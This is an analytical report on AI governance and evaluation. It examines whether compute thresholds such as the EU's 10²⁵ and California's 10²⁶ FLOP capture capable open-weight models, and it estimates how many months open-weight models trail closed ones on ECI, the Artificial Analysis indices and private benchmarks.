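| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 | 1.6–15 | 14% | 141 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 4.4 | 0.44–44 | 28% | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 | 0.42–42 | 27% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 | 0.58–58 | 35% | 148 |

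The percentages are calculated on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They probably overstate the uncertainty about the open models, because their developers tend to publish parameter counts and sometimes token counts.

If the EU's threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, it works poorly for these eight. On the central compute estimates, GPT-4 is above the threshold and all four open models are below it, even though each open model scores at least 15 points higher than GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute, although the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

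The American threshold of 10²⁶ is less ambiguous, because even the top of Kimi K2.5's range is well below it. None of these open models is likely to fall under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ probably wouldn't cover them either. Lowering it to 4 × 10²⁴ would cover all four on the central estimates, but also more of the smaller developers that Sacks worries about.

Some newer open models are much larger, with up to 2.78 trillion parameters. Size alone does not put them over a threshold, because only the active parameters count. The formula shows what it would take:

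| Training tokens | Active parameters needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Active parameters needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 111 billion | 1.11 trillion |
| 30 trillion | 56 billion | 556 billion |
| 45 trillion | 37 billion | 370 billion |

A model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would reach the EU's threshold with about three times as much training data, and the American threshold with about thirty times as much. The same calculation works for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo, given reliable figures for their active parameters and training tokens.

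### Why lawmakers start with compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. A regulator can therefore learn about the model before its weights exist, which is impossible with tests of a finished model. Early notice matters most for weights that nobody could recall after publication. The EU's notification rule uses this advance knowledge by starting the notification period when a company learns that it will cross the threshold.

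Compute is also easy to define and expensive to acquire, so a threshold spares universities and most small companies from paperwork. More compute generally makes a model better when the training method stays the same. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls control of computing resources a central lever for governing AI, and lists proposals to require reporting, monitoring or even a ban above certain amounts. Barnett's paper is about the difficulty that arises because training methods change.

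All of this supports using compute as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It gives much less support to a rule that exempts every model below the threshold. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53, which uses the same figure, a year later.

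### How efficiency weakens a fixed threshold

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Patel and Han (2026) measured this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times.

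If those two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han's largest models used less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so the rate for large models could be quite different. But their materials were all public, so an open-weight developer could have used every improvement.

A simple formula shows what this does to a threshold. If a capability first takes C operations to reach, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it drops to a threshold T after

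t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln r years

Suppose a closed model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the compute needed to match it falls 1.9-fold a year, a developer could match it with 10²⁶ operations after about 21 months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, this would take 12 months. From then on, someone could publish an equally capable model without crossing the threshold in California or New York.

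### Distillation and inference compute

Distillation further reduces the compute a developer needs, because the developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without having to train the stronger one too. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this amount is small. If a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold. The student's total excludes the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

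Training-compute thresholds do not count inference compute. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Some of that gain comes from extra training, which does count toward a threshold. The rest depends on how long the model runs, which the user decides when the weights are open.

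### Kaplan's figures for Claude

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that a fixed compute threshold can also miss leading closed models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people outside the company had usually overestimated the compute, and that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the 10²⁶ FLOP figure.

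These numbers are hard to reconcile with other estimates of training compute at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 in March 2023, that growth would give 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026. This is close to Sacks's figure for leading models and at least 26 times as much as most of the year's Claude models used.

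In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, he argues, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Monitoring would then remain useful if the dangerous capabilities appear only at that level.

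Kaplan expects the problem to grow, and thinks a developer may eventually be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. A rule based on a company's total computing power would cover these uses, which a rule based on a single training run misses.

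### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Unlike compute, it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method.

Loss does not reflect the next stage of training, however. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its reasoning model o3 had 0.902, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, against 137 for GPT-4.5. Three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and early 2025 had almost the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their loss figures cannot be compared.

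Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers do not pay for low loss. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research the models do themselves. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories would test models before release. In November, Anthropic already had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, 6.9 points above its best public model, so a comparison with public models alone would have made the closed frontier look nearer than it was.

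## Benchmark indices and the lag in months behind closed models

Test scores measure capability more directly than repository counts or training compute do. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, the ECI, and estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Using a stricter rule for when one model has caught up with another raises the estimate to six months. For individual models released since 2024, estimates range from about one month to nearly ten, depending on the index.

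### Why one test is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within a few years and some within months. Strong models then all score near the top, so the scores no longer separate them. WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, can't distinguish OpenAI's o1 from its stronger successor o3. A very hard test can't separate weak models. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

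Researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, which breaks the continuous record. This makes the lag hard to measure, because the calculation compares a new open-weight model with closed models that may be a year old, and often nobody has run both on the same test. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

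### How ECI joins the tests

ECI adapts item response theory (IRT), which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly that expected score rises as capability increases.

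WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This means ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty but gives little information about those far above or below it.

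The formula also works in reverse. For a score p, written as a fraction,

C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has an estimated capability of about 150, as does a model that scores 59% on WeirdML. The two models can be compared even if neither has been evaluated on the other's benchmark.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program starts from rough values for every C, D and α, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place all the benchmarks on one scale. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the program assigns the second test a higher difficulty. It uses no information about release dates, training compute or who made a model.

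Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because the scores alone do not determine it. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. The current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

An ECI score means little by itself, but differences between scores can be interpreted. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the evaluation group METR's "time horizon" at the index's launch. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. By that conversion, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

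### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues tested whether the result depends on which benchmarks they included. They dropped some at random, refitted the model and repeated this 100 times. The estimated pace of progress stayed within about 20% of its original value in 95% of the trials. An S-shaped curve did no better than a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

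The bigger weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. The general lag could therefore overstate or understate the lag in a particular skill, which is why Epoch AI estimates the lag in cyber capabilities separately.

Standard IRT uses results for individual questions, while ECI uses a model's average on each benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable. ECI scores therefore depend somewhat arbitrarily on the choice of benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, it would count twice. The 38 benchmarks in the paper also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper, and two of its researchers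 helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

### Epoch AI's calculation for early 2026

Epoch AI calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, the steps were:

1. Find the available open-weight model with the highest ECI score.
2. Compare it with the models that had successively held the overall record.
3. Find the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
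4. Count the days since that date.

The third step depends on what "significantly better" means. ECI scores are estimates, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance. Epoch AI accounts for this by bootstrapping. It draws benchmark scores at random from the full collection, with replacement, until it has a new collection of the same size, in which some scores repeat and others are missing. It then recalculates every model's ECI from the new collection and repeats the process many times.

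Each recalculation gives a score for the open-weight model and one for the older record-holder. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of them, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. Comparing the two models within the same recalculation matters because some errors affect both. For example, a collection that happens to stretch the top of the scale will raise both scores without changing which is higher.

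Suppose, with invented figures, that Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro in 60 of 1,000 recalculations and GPT-5.3 Codex in 30. It would count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, at 6%, but not with GPT-5.3 Codex, at 3%. GPT-5.3 Codex took the record on 5 February 2026, so on 1 May Kimi K2.6's lag would be about 85 days.

The average lag under this rule was four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model's central score must be higher than the closed model's. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

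The 5% rule favours open-weight models. It counts a model as having caught up unless the data show otherwise, so uncertainty shortens the lag. A model with few or erratic test results is more likely to come out ahead in 5% of the recalculations than one with the same central score and more data. This error is useful for someone preparing defences, because four months is closer to the shortest lag that the evidence allows, but the stricter rule is better for a central estimate.

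### The same months worked out by hand

Epoch AI published the scores behind its estimate, so readers can trace the strict version model by model. The table uses only central scores. The lag runs from the release of the first closed model that scored higher than the open-weight one.

| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points | First closed model to score higher | Lag, from first day to last |
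|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 7.7 | o3, April 2025 | 260 to 285 days |
| 27 January–6 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro, then three others (154.2 to 157.7) | 6.0 to 9.5 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 173 to 242 days |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 7.8 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 243 to 255 days |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 Pro, then GPT-5.5 Pro (157.7 to 159.4) | 6.1 to 7.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153 to 191 days |

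The gap averages 8.1 points over all 148 days, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The lag is 7.0 months, one month more than Epoch AI reports for its stricter rule. The source of the extra month is unclear.

Under a strict rule, a small change in score can change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1 initially scored 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5, which gave it a lag at release of 243 days. By September, Epoch AI had recalculated the index with new data, and GLM-5.1 had risen to 150.85, above GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The first closed model ahead of it was then Gemini 3 Pro, released more than three months after GPT-5, so the lag fell to 140 days. Some tolerance for error makes sense when scores can move this much, although 5% is a convention and another threshold would give a different lag.

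### Why 8 points is about 7 months, not 4

Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, closed models would take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

to cover the 8-point gap. For 8 points to equal four months, the frontier would have to rise by 24 points a year. Epoch AI likens the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart.

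The two headline figures don't match, mainly because they treat uncertainty differently. The gap in points uses the scores without allowing for uncertainty, while the lag in months allows for it in the open-weight model's favor, under the 5% rule. Without that allowance the lag is six months, much closer to seven. At 14 points a year, the two-month difference between the rules is worth about 2.3 points, so the 5% rule in effect disregards a deficit of two or three points.

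The frontier also advances in steps, while the conversion assumes a constant rate. In the May scores, the highest closed-model score did not change from 11 December to 5 February, then rose three times in four weeks. The lag therefore depends on whether the open-weight score falls just above or just below one of these steps.

A gap in points converts to a fixed number of months only while the pace of improvement stays constant. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would have equaled 16 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also cautions that the faster pace may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check, so the rate of 14 points a year and the conversion of 8 points to seven months may not apply to them.

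### Whether the lag has grown since 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Its more detailed figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The 2026 estimates of four months and 8 points are well within those ranges.

Epoch AI also averaged the lag differently in its two estimates. In 2025, it measured the lag at each capability level and averaged across levels. In 2026, it averaged across days, which gives more weight to long waits between open-weight releases. The rise from three months to four could come partly from this change, so it is weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling behind.

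The lag also varies widely around its average. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

New models can also be missing from an index when someone calculates the lag. In October 2025, gpt-oss-120b had too few results to receive an ECI score, and Epoch AI warned that the measured gap was probably too large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was missing from the May 2026 scores for a month after its release. That omission didn't affect the lag, because the model later scored lower than Kimi K2.6.

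### The Artificial Analysis indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two general indices. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter. One test gives models tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of files to search.

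The company sets these weights itself, whereas ECI estimates the difficulty of each test from the results. The company also replaces tests when it issues a new version, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The Substack writer datamager examined the company's data for individual tests and found only two whose difficulty still exceeded the ability of frontier models.

The index can still measure a lag if every model, old and new, has a score on the same version. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with version 4.1 in June 2026. The analysis keeps only the 23 of 324 releases that beat every earlier open-weight model. For each, it measures the time back to the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was 3.4 months behind. The smallest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro,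 and the largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

The second index, the Progress Index, is closer to ECI. Artificial Analysis builds it using item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. The most recent estimates, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, use this index.

### How the lag grows between releases

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score and the day its weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

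By 3 December, the lag was 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337, but 29 more days had passed since Fable 5.1 came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Its weights had come out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same level.

The lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then drops, so a chart of it over time has a sawtooth shape. New closed models do not affect the lag directly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, the gap in points widened immediately, but the lag kept growing by one day per day.

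A figure taken on release day is therefore the lowest point of each tooth. If a model is L days behind at release and the next open-weight record comes T days later, the average lag over that period is about

L + T ÷ 2

If Kimi K3.1 Pro kept the open-weight record for 90 days, its lag would grow to 154 days just before the next record and average 109 days. Epoch AI's average over days includes this growth, but Raschka's release-day figures and all of yaroslavvb's figures exclude it. The release-day lag measures how long defenders had before a particular capability became available to everyone, while the current lag measures the age of the best freely available capability.

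### Two indices, opposite trends

Raschka also gives release-day lags for several earlier models. Using the same definition, these models' lags on ECI can be calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The table shows both sets of lags, converted to months.

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Index | Lag on ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.3 | Progress | 1.1 |
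| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | Intelligence 4.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | Progress | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | Intelligence 4.1 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | Intelligence 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 | Progress | 4.4 |

The two sources differ on both the size of the lag and whether it is growing or shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, open-weight models closed in on the frontier between late 2024 and mid-2026, but on ECI they fell further behind.

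The disagreement comes partly from how version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index ranks older models. Its tests were hard in 2026, so older models cluster near the bottom, and yaroslavvb warns that their order there is noisy. The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek-V3 is probably the least reliable figure in the table, and much of the apparent narrowing disappears without it.

The lag also depends on which closed models are included. ECI includes OpenAI's expensive Pro versions, and the first closed model to score above Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. If only standard versions count, the first was GPT-5.5, which came out seven weeks later, and the lag drops to 2.8 months.

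Neither point explains why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lag differs between the two indices. On the Intelligence Index it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, released two months earlier. On ECI it fell just short of GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier. Even if its ECI score were at the top of its 90% interval, the lag would be 5.2 months. The most likely cause is that the model does relatively well on the kinds of task in the Intelligence Index, but the total scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

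Most of the 2026 evidence is consistent with a lag of three to seven months. Claims that the lag is shrinking or growing need more support, because the direction of the trend depends on the index.

### Which dates to compare

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights weeks later. Measuring the lag to the service launch makes it look shorter. For safety controls, the lag should be measured to the date the weights are published, because until then the developer can still monitor users and withdraw the model. Raschka uses that date. Epoch AI's tables give one release date for each version of a model, without a separate date for its weights.

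Closed models raise a similar question about which date to use. Epoch AI's May data show that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and made it available to the public on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add 117 days to the lag of any open-weight model that o3 was the first to beat. The release date is better for comparing what the public could use, while the announcement date is better evidence of when the capability existed.

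Some closed models stay private for much longer or never come out. Epoch AI and Raschka acknowledge that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. Kaplan disclosed, for example, that Anthropic had a model well above its best public one in November 2026. Open-weight developers may hold models back too, but outsiders cannot download the weights of an unpublished model. Counting private closed models would therefore lengthen the lag between when a capability first exists and when it becomes available in open weights.

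Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks.

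## Private benchmarks and whether public scores flatter open-weight models

A developer can raise a model's score on a published test without making the model much better at anything else. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, public tests make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Some of that difference probably comes from training on the tests. But testers also run fewer open-weight models on private tests and may set them up badly, and either problem would make the lag on those tests look longer.

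### How a published test gets into training

Contamination is the most direct way a public benchmark score can become inflated. Developers collect training text from the web, where the benchmark's questions and answers may appear on many pages. Unless a developer filters those pages out thoroughly, the model can memorise the answers.

Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the questions. Its expected score is 20% + (80% × 0.6), or 68%. On a benchmark with the slope that WeirdML has in the ECI, those extra 8 percentage points look like 4.4 ECI points, or nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, they look like about six weeks of progress. An index built from dozens of tests dilutes the error, unless many of the tests are contaminated.

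A developer can also train on similar data. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in training environments, which are practice tasks that a program can grade. Leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new environments, and the developers following them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. An environment can closely resemble a benchmark without containing any of its questions. A developer can also try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best on the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares a model trained to a benchmark to a high school student taught to the SAT. This is called overfitting, which means that the score rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

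Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents models from memorising them and makes it much harder for developers to choose the version of a model that scores best. Developers can still train on similar tasks. For example, a program generated the 100 positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, and they appear nowhere else, but a developer could generate any number of other positions to train on. Scores on private benchmarks can therefore be inflated too, though probably by less than scores on public ones.

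### Timing 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), which the team behind WeirdML posted on LessWrong, compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones, using about 110 data points.

For each benchmark, the team set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts once.

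The team dates each lag to the open-weight model's release. Dating it to the closed model's release would make recent lags look too short. If a closed model came out two months ago, the only lags that can be measured so far are two months or less.

On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups of tests share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. The lag also moves in the same direction on ECI, but not on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Counting only Chinese open-weight models makes little difference after July 2024.

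No benchmark has tested every model, so someone has to decide which data points to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 examined each threshold and rejected it if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. The team then restored some of the rejected data points but did not remove any that Claude had accepted. It published the data, the code and the reasons for each choice.

### What the 8 to 10 months measure

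One commenter asked why one data point put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind when Grok 4, which scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, was only about six months older. The team replied that it assigns an open-weight model the lag at every level that model is the first open-weight one to reach, including levels well below its own score.

In an invented example of this effect, closed models pass 30% on a test in January, 35% in March, 40% in June and 45% in August. No open-weight model reaches 30% until November, when one scores 46%. That model passes all four scores at once, so the lags are ten, eight, five and three months. They average 6.5 months, though the model is at most three months behind.

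The private figure therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's average of four months on ECI, which is based only on the best open-weight model's own level. It is more useful to compare it with the team's public figure. The private lag is nearly twice as long as the public one.

Patchy testing could account for part of that. If testers skip an open-weight model, the measured lags keep growing until they test a later one, which then ends several of them at once. The commenter noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for Kimi K2, in November 2025, and that ARC-AGI-2 had no official score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CAISI had measured that model at 46%, but the team left the result out because CAISI uses a different set-up. CAISI's scores for two closed models were about six points below the official ones. The team agreed that an official score close to CAISI's would add some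 lags of about five months, and said such results could affect the estimate.

The two groups also differ in who ran the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 audited where the scores came from, with these results:

| Source of scores | Private benchmarks | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, comparable settings | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
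| Mostly independent, with a caveat | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Largely self-reported or submitted | None | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench |

Only the public benchmarks include scores reported by the developers themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, the result for the first open-weight model to cross each threshold always comes from its developer. If developers choose favourable settings for their own models, the lag measured on public benchmarks could be shorter even if no model was trained on the test.

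Four of the eight private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its "semi-private" questions to closed models through the developers' own interfaces, but to open-weight models through other companies' servers. Any leak would probably raise closed models' scores and so lengthen the measured lag.

Chance may add a little more to closed models' measured lead. The first model to pass a threshold often has a lucky score, and testers usually run more closed models, so a closed model is more likely to get a lucky score early.

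Private tests also saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The test can still measure how long open-weight models take to reach that level, but not how far closed models have advanced beyond it.

### CAISI's public and private software tests

A comparison by one tester avoids some of these difficulties. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two software benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified is public and has 489 problems from 12 popular GitHub repositories. For each problem, a model receives the code and a description of a reported fault, and has to fix the fault. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result.

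The last two columns give each closed model's odds of passing a test case divided by GLM-5.2's odds. The odds are passes divided by failures, calculated from the scores.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Odds against GLM-5.2, public | Odds against GLM-5.2, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3 | 41.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 73.6 | 43.8 | – | – |
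| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 grows from 12 points on the public test to 19 on the private one, as one would expect if Z.ai had overfitted to the public test.

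But a difference in difficulty alone could widen the gap this much, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. Comparing the odds of a correct answer removes most of this effect, and Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The extra 7 points are also only slightly more than the combined standard error, which is about 6.5 points if CAISI's margins are standard errors.

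GPT-5.5's results are better evidence. The model's odds advantage over GLM-5.2 rises from 1.4 on SWE-Bench Verified to 5.0 on PortBench, which is too large a change to attribute to chance or difficulty. But Opus 4.8 also beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and trails it by 17 points on PortBench, and both models are closed. Perhaps Anthropic overfitted to SWE-Bench Verified too, or perhaps GPT-5.5 is especially good at translating programs. The tests require different skills, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for PortBench, so the scores alone can't establish which explanation is right.

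### Unusual machine learning and half-built furniture

Another way to look for overfitting is to use tasks that few developers would think to train for. WeirdML asks models to write code for 19 strange machine-learning problems. A model gets five attempts in each run and is scored on its best one.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, in line with the 14 months that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V2 took on ECI. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.1 months behind on ECI, but it did not match o1-preview on WeirdML. An improved version in May 2025 also fell short, and new models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai only roughly matched DeepSeek's. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model had reached its level on WeirdML. This is one test with few data points, and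 the team called its conclusions tentative, but it suggests that an average can hide a much longer lag on unfamiliar work.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a visual reasoning test that asks models to find the mistakes in partly assembled IKEA furniture. Its researchers had first tried following a model's assembly instructions almost literally, as a robot would, with often chaotic results, according to Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026). The test has 60 photos from three builds (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

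If each photo is one question, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, roughly what the frontier gained each month. Seven months is therefore a rough estimate, but it is still longer than Epoch AI's general average. Overfitting on other tests or weaker training on images could explain the difference.

### Weak models or weak set-ups

Lambert, who also co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American laboratories do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their position to overfitting alone. He acknowledges that open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but says they do unexpectedly well on many other obscure tests. He finds them less robust in use, because they handle long inputs less well and he has to restart them more often during long tasks.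 Still, he does not consider them a fundamentally different class of model.

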